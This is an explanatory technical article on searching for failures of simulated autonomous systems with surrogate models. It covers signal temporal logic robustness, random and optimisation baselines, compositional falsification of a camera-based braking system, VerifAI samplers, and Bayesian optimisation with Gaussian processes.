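# Learned surrogate models in the search for failures of simulated autonomous systems

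## How failures are searched for in simulation, and what a learned model adds

Falsification is the search, in simulation, for an input that makes an engineered system violate a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to driver-assistance software, aircraft controllers, gearboxes and other software-controlled machines. A simulated crash uses only computing time, but a search can need a lot of it. One run of a detailed simulator takes anywhere from seconds to more than an hour, and failures in a mature system are rare, so finding one may take hundreds or thousands of runs. Many methods therefore fit a surrogate to the runs already made. A surrogate is a fast learned model that predicts the outcome of an untried input, and the search uses its predictions to choose the next input to simulate. How much computing time a surrogate saves depends on how the search would have gone without it, so the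 baselines are random sampling and optimisation with no learned model.

### The simulator as a black box

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setup. A system under test, such as a car's braking software, runs in a simulated environment. The tester chooses disturbances in that environment, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The simulator then produces a trajectory, a record of what happened over time, which counts as a failure if it violates a requirement. The requirement usually covers both the system and its environment, since a collision, for example, involves the pedestrian as well as the car.

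A system is a black box when its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. A neural network with millions of weights is a black box even if anyone can read the weights. Formal verification, which works from a known mathematical model, can prove that no failure exists, but it often scales badly to large systems. Black-box search cannot provide that proof. It can show that a system can fail by finding a single failing run, but a long series of passes only raises confidence that the system will not fail. Falsification in the strict sense means finding any one failing input. Corso and colleagues distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures occur, both of which require a probability model of the disturbances.

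The input to a simulation is often a signal that varies over time, and no search can try every possible curve. The tester therefore describes the signal by its values at a few control points and uses a rule to fill in the rest. The standard teaching example is the Automatic Transmission benchmark, a simulated car with a four-speed gearbox. It takes a throttle signal between 0 and 100 and a brake signal between 0 and 325, and returns the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) describe the throttle by seven values and the brake by three, spaced evenly over 50 seconds and joined by a smooth curve. Each input is then ten numbers, so the search covers a ten-dimensional box.

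The format of the input signals can determine whether a search finds a failure. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition among verification tools, includes a falsification category with two input formats. In one, participants choose the shape of the signals. In the other, the signals are piecewise constant and, for the gearbox, change at most once every five time units. One gearbox requirement says that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of uniform random search on this requirement. With participant-chosen signals, one run in ten found a violation, after 923 simulations. With piecewise constant signals, all ten runs found one, after 20.5 simulations on average. A comparison between two search methods therefore means little unless both used the same input format.

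Choosing the input signal freely is unrealistic for systems that use cameras or lidar, because the sensor data depends on what the system does. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* for using a description of the environment as the input and letting the simulation generate the sensor data.

### From a requirement to a number

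Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. The smallest statements compare a signal with a bound, in the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the output values at time t. Larger statements combine smaller ones with "not", "and", "or" and the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which has a time window [a, b]. "If A then B" is written as "not A, or B".

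Every STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. Its size gives the margin. The rules build it up from the parts:

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | the comparison is true now | h(x(t)) |
| not A | A fails | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two robustness values |
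| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the smallest robustness of A in the window |
| eventually[a,b] A | A holds at some moment in the window | the largest robustness of A in the window |
| A until[a,b] B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds up to then | the largest value, over moments t′ in the window, of the smaller of B's robustness at t′ and A's lowest robustness up to t′ |

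For example, the gearbox requirement that speed stays at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds is written always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). The comparison gives the margin 120 − speed, and "always" takes the minimum of that margin over the 20 seconds, which is the robustness. A run whose speed peaks at 112 in that window has a robustness of 8, while one that peaks at 121 has a robustness of −1 and is a counterexample.

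Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show how small the margin between meeting and violating a requirement can be. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 at the twentieth second, and the robustness is 0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement's time window has ended by then, so it still holds. Full throttle at all seven points lowers the robustness to −0.21, which is a violation.

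Robustness ranks the run at 112 and the run at 119.6, whereas a pass/fail verdict would record only that both passed. According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, this is why optimisation can be used to find failures: the search reduces the robustness value until it drops below zero. Robustness is one kind of fitness function, which is a number that guides a search. Collision-avoidance searches commonly use a simpler one, the smallest distance between the two parties during the run.

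### What random draws achieve

Uniform random search ignores robustness. It draws each input evenly from the allowed ranges, simulates it and looks at the verdict. Suppose a fraction p of the input space fails. Each draw then passes with probability 1 − p, the draws are independent, and all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

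If each random draw has probability p = 0.001 of producing a failure, the chance of finding at least one in N = 1,500 draws, the budget in ARCH-COMP, is about 78%. The first failure takes 1/p draws on average, here 1,000. At p = 0.01, 1,500 draws almost always include a failure and the average falls to 100 draws, so a more sophisticated method can save little time if simulations are quick. At p = 0.0001, the chance of finding a failure in 1,500 draws is only 14%.

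Violations of the speed requirement are among the harder ones to find. Khandait and colleagues report that random search found none in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. If one input in a thousand failed, the chance of 15,000 passes in a row would be about three in ten million, so the fraction of failing inputs is almost certainly well below one in a thousand.

Any driver would know to cause this failure by pressing the throttle fully and not braking, though. It is rare only because the inputs that cause it fill a small part of the input space. If four of the ten numbers each have to lie in one particular tenth of their range, one input in ten thousand qualifies. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from hiding the meaning of the numbers. They had a language model, gpt-5-nano, propose inputs for this requirement. With unlabelled dimensions and only robustness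 as feedback, it needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt named the throttle, the brake and the speed and stated the formula, it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. A surrogate fitted to numbers alone starts without that information and has to make up for it with simulations.

### Optimisation without a learned model

In the generic loop described by Zhang and colleagues, a search method proposes an input based on all earlier inputs and their robustness values, simulates it, and computes its robustness. The loop repeats until the robustness value is negative or the budget runs out. Methods differ in how they choose the next input.

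Simulated annealing searches by a random walk. At each step it picks a candidate near the current input and always moves there if the candidate scores lower. If the candidate scores higher by some amount d, it moves there with probability exp(−βd), where β is a setting that grows during the search. With β = 1, a step that raises the robustness score by 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance; with β = 5 it has an 8% chance. Accepting more of these worse candidates early on helps the walk escape local minima. *B-Splines for Sparse Grids* (2019) repeats the textbook guarantee that annealing finds the global optimum if it runs long enough, but this guarantee is of little use when each step takes minutes. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) argues that the exploration is fairly unguided and that the many iterations it needs are impractical for complex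 models. Annealing is still used. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, and treats 300 iterations without progress as a sign of a local minimum.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the better ones. The stretching captures relations between inputs, for instance that more throttle helps when the brake is off. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) uses CMA-ES as its only optimising baseline from the toolbox Breach, because CMA-ES had beaten the alternatives in an earlier comparison.

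Genetic algorithms also keep a population of inputs. They combine good inputs (crossover) and alter some at random (mutation). They can handle choices such as "rain or snow" that have no natural order, and they work with any fitness function.

All of these methods learn something as they search, so learning alone does not distinguish them from surrogate methods. Elimelech and colleagues call a technique "active" if it learns a model of how inputs map to robustness and "passive" if it does not. They count the cross-entropy method as passive because it learns a distribution from which to draw the next inputs but does not predict the robustness of a given input. CMA-ES is also passive by this definition.

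### Where robustness misleads

The robustness values that guide an optimiser can lead it in the wrong direction or give it no direction. The clearest example is a plateau, a large region of the input space where robustness is constant. Requirements about gears in the transmission model can produce plateaus because the gear signal takes only the values 1 to 4. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, found that CMA-ES then almost always stops immediately, because neighbouring inputs all have the same robustness.

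The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, an input from which every small change raises robustness even though a failure exists elsewhere. The minimum and maximum operations in the robustness rules, combined with the simulator's nonlinear behaviour, tend to produce many local minima.

Robustness can also hide progress toward a failure when it combines signals on different scales. Zhang and colleagues consider the requirement that speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, its robustness is the larger of two margins, 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. If the engine turns at 3,000 rpm and the car travels at 25, the margins are 1,000 and 5, so the robustness is 1,000. Slowing the car to 15 meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the robustness stays at 1,000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would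 make the imbalance sixty times worse, even though the car would behave the same. Corso and colleagues point out that rescaling the signals helps only if the tester knows their ranges beforehand. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the two margins separate and use a bandit algorithm, which divides effort among options of unknown value, to choose which margin to reduce next.

Ernst and Fejlek measured what these defects can do to an optimiser. Their requirement was that whenever the engine is at 4,770 rpm or above, it must stay above 1,000 rpm for the following second. They started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs, and after 2,500 simulations only 12 of the 50 runs had found the known counterexample. They then used "and" to add a second clause about the car's speed. The same counterexample violated the combined requirement, but no run succeeded. The margin of an "and" is the smaller of its clauses'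 margins. Speed margins are in the tens and engine margins in the hundreds or thousands, so the search was probably lowering the speed margin most of the time instead of the engine margin.

According to the random-search formula, random search would also reach CMA-ES's 24% success rate within 2,500 draws if about one input in 9,000 failed. If the failing region were larger, random search would have at least matched CMA-ES. The extra clause would not have affected it, because random search does not use robustness values. A surrogate method therefore needs to be compared with both baselines, because it may beat an optimiser stuck on a plateau and still do worse than random search.

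### What a surrogate can stand in for

In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) repeated two of their earlier experiments and classified 14 papers that add surrogates to a search, first by the surrogate's purpose. In eight papers, the surrogate computes the fitness. The search proceeds as before, but the surrogate supplies many of the scores, using less computation than the simulator would. In three, the surrogate guides test generation, for example by marking out a region where failures cluster so that new candidates come from inside it. In the other three, it selects individuals, such as the members of the starting population.

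These jobs expose the search to different errors. A surrogate that filters candidates discards the ones it rates as poor and passes the rest to the simulator. If it passes on a poor candidate, the search wastes one simulation run, but the result can be used to correct the model. If it discards an input that would have caused a failure, the mistake goes unnoticed because that input is never simulated. Some methods guard against this with an ensemble of surrogates, accepting the prediction when the models agree and running the simulation when they differ widely. Four of the 14 papers use this approach, three filter with a single surrogate, and seven use a single surrogate to generate tests and run the real system only to check them.

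*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) allows for traces computed by solving a surrogate's equations as well as traces recorded from the system under test. The same robustness rules apply to both. However, only a trace from the system under test can establish a failure, so any failure found in the surrogate must be checked on that system, and is spurious if it occurs only in the surrogate.

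Surrogates also differ in what they approximate. In six of the 14 papers, the surrogate imitates the system's dynamics. For example, it predicts a speed curve from a throttle signal, and the tester applies the exact STL rules to that curve. In the other eight, it predicts a robustness value or a pass/fail verdict directly from the control points. Nejati and colleagues see an advantage in modelling the dynamics, because only the system's behaviour is approximated and the scoring stays exact, while a model of the score adds noise from the scoring as well. A simulated curve also provides many training points, while a score provides only one. A model of the dynamics can serve several requirements without refitting, and it need not reproduce the plateaus and jumps that the requirement introduces.

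A model that predicts the score has to learn only one number instead of several curves over time, and it need not be accurate about behaviour irrelevant to the requirement. But this approach has all the defects of robustness described above. Bayesian optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, fits a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Elimelech and colleagues warn that its usual smoothness assumption can fail when a requirement combines several clauses. Nejati and colleagues leave open which approach suits which situation and call for more experiments.

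Twelve of the 14 papers refit the surrogate as new simulations arrive, and the other two use hand-built models. Refitting makes sense when failures are rare, because the first batch of runs will usually contain none. The early model therefore has the least data around failures, where its accuracy matters most to the search.

### Counting simulations and counting time

The two most common measures in the literature are the falsification rate and the mean or median number of simulations a search needed. The falsification rate is the share of repeated searches that find a violation within the simulation budget. Participants in ARCH-COMP are asked to run ten searches per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each.

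Counting simulations has the merit that others can reproduce the figure on any computer. Execution time depends on the machine, and the competitors run their tools on different ones. The weakness is that a count treats the surrogate's own work as free. Let s be the time for one simulation and m the time spent fitting and querying the model for each simulation made. A surrogate search that needs n simulations beats a plain search that needs N when n(s + m) is less than Ns, or equivalently when

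m/s < N/n − 1.

A method that halves the number of simulations therefore saves time if the model work per run takes less time than the run itself. The count n must include the initial runs that train the first model and the runs used on spurious failures. Tuning the surrogate takes additional time, and Khandait and colleagues note that some tools need it for every experiment. Random draws have another advantage when many machines are available, because no draw has to wait for the result of another.

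On the gearbox, a search method's own computation can take more time than it saves in simulation. Part-X, a surrogate method in the competition, is reported with a simulation-time ratio, whose exact definition the organisers still intend to settle. The ratio is 70.7% for the speed requirement and 52.8% for a requirement on engine speed, which suggests that nearly half the time on the latter went into something other than simulating. The language-model search of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues uses no surrogate, but it also spends time outside the simulator. On the same engine-speed requirement, it needed one simulation where random search needed 7.6. However, an iteration on the gearbox took 81.8 seconds on average with their strongest model. With their quickest it took 4.4 seconds, including the simulation, so 7.6 simulations cannot take much more than half a minute, and random search takes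 less time than the strongest model. If each simulation took 84 minutes, as it does for one satellite model cited by Nejati and colleagues, the language model's 80 seconds would matter little.

When simulators are too slow for full experiments, researchers sometimes report an estimated execution time. They count the simulations run on quick models and multiply that number by the time one simulation takes on a slow model. This assumes that any reduction in simulations on the quick models carries over to the slow ones.

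The published averages also need careful reading. With only ten searches, a method whose true falsification rate is 78% will succeed in all ten about one time in twelve, and in six or fewer about one time in six. The competition also computes the mean number of simulations over successful searches only, which can make a method that seldom succeeds look better than it is. On SB3, one of its synthetic benchmarks, random search succeeded in one of ten searches, with a mean of 8 simulations, while the surrogate-based tool ARIsTEO succeeded in eight of ten, with a mean of 203.5. If each unsuccessful search counts at its full 1,500 simulations, random search used about 13,500 simulations per failure found, and ARIsTEO about 580.

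## A classifier analyser working with a temporal-logic falsifier: emergency braking

The gearbox benchmark takes ten numbers as input, but a braking system with a camera takes millions, because every image is part of its input. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an automatic emergency braking system in which a neural network reports whether camera images show an obstacle ahead. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million values between 0 and 255, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, almost all of them noise that no camera would ever record. No search can cover all these images in combination with the car's speed and distance.

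Testing the network alone does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to write a formula over pixels that states when an image contains a car, so there is no requirement to falsify. Many of the network's errors are also harmless, such as missing a car that is still far away. Dreossi and colleagues therefore state the requirement for the whole vehicle, in STL, and split the search in two, an approach they call compositional falsification. The falsification toolbox Breach searches over speeds and distances, a separate program called the ML analyser searches over images, and the two exchange results.

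### Two stand-ins for the classifier

The method starts by taking the network out of the simulation:

1. Replace the network with a stand-in that is always right. Images no longer matter, because the stand-in takes the true answer from the simulator. Breach simulates a sample of speeds and distances and estimates U⁺, the set of starting states from which the requirement holds.
2. Replace the network with a stand-in that is always wrong, and estimate the corresponding set U⁻.
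3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference, U⁺ \ U⁻, contains the states that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe when perception always fails. The authors call it the region of uncertainty.
4. Have the ML analyser look for misclassified images that belong to states in this region.
5. Run the original system, with the real network, on those states and images. Any violation is a counterexample.
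6. If the misclassifications turn out to be harmless, revise the region and return to step 4, until a counterexample appears or the budget runs out.

Outside the region of uncertainty, the network's answer should make no difference. A state in both U⁺ and U⁻ is safe whether or not the camera works, for instance because the car is slow and the obstacle is far away. A state outside U⁺ leads to a collision even with perfect perception, either because the controller is at fault or because the car is too close to stop. The algorithm returns these collision states as failures too. At that point they have been found only with the stand-in, so a careful tester would run them again with the real network.

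Step 2 is optional. Without it, the whole of U⁺ serves as the region of uncertainty, and the analyser has more images to examine.

### How the analyser searches the images

The analyser searches over a few features of a scene rather than over pixels. Each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a function written for the purpose turns any combination of values into an image. In the main example, the scene is a desert road with one car on it. The three features are the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture, so the search space is a cube.

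The analyser picks points in the cube, generates the image for each, and records whether the network detects the car. It then interpolates between the points to get a function that predicts the network's output anywhere in the cube. To check this function, the analyser draws new points and counts how often the prediction differs from the network's output. If they differ at more than a chosen fraction of the new points, it adds more points and interpolates again. Nothing guarantees that this loop ends, although the authors report that it always did in practice.

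The interpolated function is the surrogate in this method. It is unusual because it imitates a single component and does not predict the car's motion or the robustness of a run. Training it requires only generated images and the network, with no driving simulation.

The points come from low-discrepancy sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random draws do. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest gap, over all boxes in the space, between the share of points inside the box and the box's share of the volume. Random points leave clumps and holes. Dreossi and colleagues use two sequences that avoid them:

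- The Halton sequence writes the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in a prime base and reverses their digits behind the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 10, 11 and 100 become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each feature uses a different prime.
- The lattice sequence of m points has as its i-th point (i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}), where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point.

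The analyser was applied to AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image-recognition networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with 1,000 lattice points for each. The interpolated function disagreed with AlexNet on 26 of 300 random test images (8.67%) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (17.33%). Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in the left or right lane and miss those in the middle of the road. The paper suggests this may be because the training set had too few pictures of cars in that position.

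The 17% disagreement rate matters less here because the surrogate only proposes images, and the real network classifies each one again in step 5. The more serious weakness is that the surrogate can miss isolated errors. Inception-v3 made one such error among correct answers, and the analyser found it only because a lattice point happened to land there. Interpolation cannot reveal a similar error between two points that the network classified correctly.

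### The braking experiments

The main experiment used a model in Simulink, a tool for simulating control systems. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, starting at 0 to 40 miles per hour and 0 to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on the camera and the network, and a detection puts it into a warning mode that comes before automatic braking. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero. Because the radar takes over at 30 metres, the network can affect the outcome only when the car starts farther away than that.

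Within the region of uncertainty, the authors looked for states whose images AlexNet was likely to misclassify. The surrogate predicted these errors for dark images with the vehicle near the middle of the road. The authors then ran the full system, and they repeated two of the runs that ended in a collision, changing only the vehicle's sideways position. All five runs in the table use a brightness of 0.2.

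| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Sideways position in the image | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 | safe |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 | safe |

The paired runs are the study's best evidence. Both runs in a pair have the same speed and distance, but the outcome depends on whether the network recognises the vehicle, so the misclassification caused the collision.

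Three other candidates (28 mph at 50 metres, 24 mph at 35 metres, and 25 mph at 45 metres) proved harmless, with robustness between 7 and 10. The last differs from the first row of the table by only five metres of starting distance, but its robustness is 7.67 instead of −24.60. A search that follows decreasing robustness would have little indication that such a sharp drop was nearby.

The isolated Inception-v3 error did not cause any crashes either. Its image corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the system relies on the radar and ignores the camera. Starting from that distance, the car crashes at any initial speed from 4 to 40 mph, regardless of the network's output.

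The published figures also suggest that the analyser could have made fuller use of the region of uncertainty. It mapped the whole cube, and the relevant part was consulted afterwards. The distance feature is 0.2 at 40 metres and 0.28 at 56 metres, which implies a scale of 0 to 200 metres. The network matters only between 30 and 60 metres, so only about 150 of the 1,000 images fell in the relevant range.

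The 2019 journal version adds a second experiment, in Udacity's driving simulator. The researchers trained a small network to detect cows on the road, using part of a set of 1,000 road images. It classified 95% of the images held back for validation correctly. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to four metres either way, its rotation, and the strength of the red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images and an isolated one. Most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision, but they give no count. They used neither stand-in, so the experiment supports the search over image features but doesn't test the region of uncertainty.

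### No measured saving

Dreossi and colleagues describe their approach as efficient, but they do not compare it with random search or with a search over the whole system at once. They also do not report how many simulations it took to map U⁺ and U⁻. The experiments show that the method can find real failures, trace them to the network and filter out harmless errors.

Once the authors had chosen their features, a complete test case consisted of four numbers: speed, distance, sideways position and brightness. Uniform random search over four numbers is feasible, and it would have been the natural baseline for measuring the saving, not the number of possible images.

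As a rough example, suppose the region of uncertainty covers 10% of the starting states, the network misclassifies 5% of the images there, and half of those errors cause a collision. Random search over the full system then needs 1/(0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5) = 400 simulations on average to find a collision of this kind. The compositional method needs about two full simulations once it has a misclassified image in the region. But mapping speed and distance on a 20-by-20 grid takes 400 simulations for each of the two stand-ins, or 800 in all, so the method would take more simulations than random search to find a single failure.

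The method does better when the tester wants many failures or tests many networks. The two maps do not depend on the network, so after retraining it the tester has to repeat only the image analysis. Simulations with a stand-in also need no rendered images, so they can take much less computation than full ones.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The subtraction in step 3 assumes that a real network, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, does no worse than one of the two stand-ins. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) restate the method in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* and write only that they expect U⁺ to contain U⁻, meaning that any state that is safe with wrong perception is also safe with perfect perception.

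This may not hold for a controller with memory. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the sensor data for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. This is not a counterexample, because the car would presumably also have hit a vehicle that stayed invisible throughout. But part of the delay occurred because the detection changed, and the output of each stand-in is constant. If a backup sensor makes a state safe under both stand-ins, the method excludes that state and never tests whether intermittent detection would cause a crash there.

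The choice of features is a bigger limitation in practice. The authors wrote the function linking features to images by hand, for one car on one road, and the analyser can find only errors that appear when those features vary. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centreline. The researchers varied features including the time of day, the clouds and the position along the runway. They found that TaxiNet failed where another runway crossed its own, and that the aircraft's shadow caused errors on clear afternoons. They would have missed the shadow problem if they had fixed the time of day at noon.

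The method looks for errors in single images, while a car brakes on the basis of many. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracking software forgets an object only after nine consecutive missed detections, and which crashes after five more. If a network missed 5% of images independently, fourteen consecutive misses would practically never happen. But consecutive images look alike, so a network that misses a car once is likely to miss it again. For such a system, a cluster of misclassified images is far more dangerous than an isolated one, and the interpolated function is best at showing clusters.

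The collision in the Simulink results probably depends on how this particular controller moves from warning to braking. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops from 25 mph in about 9 metres. The radar's 30 metres should therefore be enough even if the camera misses the obstacle at 40 metres, unless the car speeds up in between.

Errors too small to notice in any one image can also add up. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that steer a car directly, in more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Large errors on recorded images always led to safety violations when the network drove the simulated car, but many other violations occurred without any such error, because small deviations accumulated. They found no conditions under which tests on recorded images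 and tests in simulation agreed with a probability above 71%. An analyser that examines images one at a time would miss the violations caused by accumulated deviations.

### VerifAI and its samplers

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that the Berkeley group built later. The tester describes a family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. VerifAI picks the values for each scene, runs the simulator, scores each run against the requirement and stores the failures in a table for analysis. In one test, a car had to change lanes around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. VerifAI found crashes in which the car changed lanes too late because the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange.

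VerifAI kept the search over meaningful features and the Halton sequence, but its standard loop no longer uses the two stand-ins and simulates the whole system for every sample. Fremont and colleagues did use an always-right stand-in to diagnose TaxiNet's failures. They repeated the failing runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate, and every run passed, so the network had caused all the failures. An always-wrong stand-in would have been hard to define because TaxiNet's network estimates an offset and an angle, which can be wrong in endless ways.

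Some of the toolkit's samplers, such as uniform random and Halton sampling, ignore earlier results, while others, such as the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, use them. The VerifAI paper calls the latter two "active", using the word more broadly than Elimelech and colleagues do. It describes active samplers as efficient at finding failures, but gives no figures for random sampling on the same task.

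Random sampling was more than enough to find failures in TaxiNet. Of over 4,000 random runs, only 55.2% met the requirement of reaching the centreline within ten seconds and staying close to it, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. At that rate, a random search finds its first failure after two or three runs. The cross-entropy method was useful for describing the failures. On a retrained network, it took about 1,200 runs to concentrate 79% of its samples between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the crossing.

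Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, compared three samplers on seven traffic scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, with 30 minutes for each. One of them, a new bandit sampler, divides the range of each feature into buckets and tends to choose buckets that have produced many failures or that it has seldom tried. This amounts to a very simple surrogate that estimates the failure rate for each feature separately, so it cannot represent combinations of features. The bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling, which the authors treat as an approximation of random sampling. It found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy method, but more varied ones.

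Running five simulators in parallel had a larger and more predictable effect. It multiplied the number of simulations by 2.7 to 5, and Halton sampling, which involves no learning, benefits from that increase.

The bandit sampler had a clearer advantage when there were several requirements. In a test at a crossroads, the car had to keep five metres away from each of five other vehicles. The cross-entropy method, given a single objective that counted only runs violating all five requirements, found none. The bandit sampler, given the requirements in order of priority, found a run that violated all five when it used parallel simulation, and one that violated four when it did not. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the use of prioritised requirements to a benchmark with 19 driving rules, in which avoiding a collision can outrank staying in lane.

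*D4+* (2025) compares Bayesian optimisation, a true surrogate method, with the cross-entropy method. VerifAI controlled the first car in a column and searched for ways to make the cars behind it crash into each other without hitting it. When the search could set throttle and brake freely every six seconds, Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 crashes against 369 for the cross-entropy method if the cars started from rest, and 1,840 against 869 if they were already at speed. The difference was much smaller when the attack followed a fixed pattern with only a few parameters, at 246 against 185 for one pattern and 178 against 169 for another.

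The surrogate therefore helped more in the larger search space. But the counts overstate the difference somewhat, because Bayesian optimisation explored less and returned to values that had already worked, so many of its crashes may be nearly identical. The figures also do not show how many crashes random draws would have produced.

### Later work on splitting the problem

The closest thing to a measured test of the compositional idea came eight years after the original paper, in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025). It analyses an emergency braking system that uses the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The analysis assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar and the laser under certain conditions. Where both guarantees apply, a proof shows that the median is accurate, so this 35% of the input space needs no testing and all simulations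 are run on the rest.

After eight hours, this method guaranteed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a whole for the same time guaranteed only 91.55%, at the same confidence level, and this method exceeded that figure within 15 minutes. In a second case, a drone flying along a wall, this method guaranteed 99.81% and whole-system testing 99.61%.

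Like Dreossi and colleagues, Vin and colleagues run fewer simulations by identifying inputs that do not need to be simulated. But Vin and colleagues aim to bound the probability of failure, and a method that does this well may not quickly find a first failure. They also model sensors as simple formulas that add an error to the true distance, so they do not have to search over images.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, divide the route instead of the vehicle. They simulate a straight road, a junction, a roundabout and a curve separately, 1,000 times each, and combine the results to estimate how often a car would meet a requirement on a longer route. Across seven routes, their estimates for a rule against driving slowly for too long were within 5.4 percentage points of the results from simulating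 the whole route directly. The largest error they discuss, for a different rule, was 11.6 points. It arose because cars entered a section in states that its separate simulations had not covered well enough.

The idea behind the region of uncertainty is now used in driving as well as in testing. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives a car's planning software hypothetical objects to find where a detection would change its decision, then uses the results to direct the object detector. On 155 simulated routes, each driven with three random seeds, this method caused fewer unnecessary episodes of hard braking than any other perception system tested.

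## Bayesian optimisation of robustness with Gaussian processes

The interpolated function in the braking study predicts a classifier's output for an untried image, but gives no indication of how reliable the prediction is. A Gaussian process gives both a prediction and a standard deviation. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values of the runs made so far and uses both numbers to choose the next run. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, set out the loop for falsification:

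1. Draw a few inputs at random, simulate them and compute their robustness. Ramezani and colleagues draw two for each input dimension, so 20 for the ten-number gearbox input.
2. If any robustness value is negative, stop.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to all the inputs and robustness values so far.
4. Find the input that scores best on the acquisition function. This step needs no simulation, because the function depends only on the fitted model.
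5. Simulate that input and compute its true robustness.
6. Stop if the value is negative or the budget has run out. Otherwise add the new run to the data and return to step 3.

This loop cannot report a spurious failure, because every suspected failure goes through the simulator in step 5. A poor model costs simulations instead.

### What the Gaussian process computes

The model assumes that similar inputs produce similar robustness, and a function called the kernel states how similar. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

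k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the robustness before any data are observed, and the length-scale ℓᵢ sets how quickly the correlation between two runs' robustness values falls as the runs differ more in input i. Fitting the model means finding the values of s and ℓᵢ that make the observed robustness values most probable.

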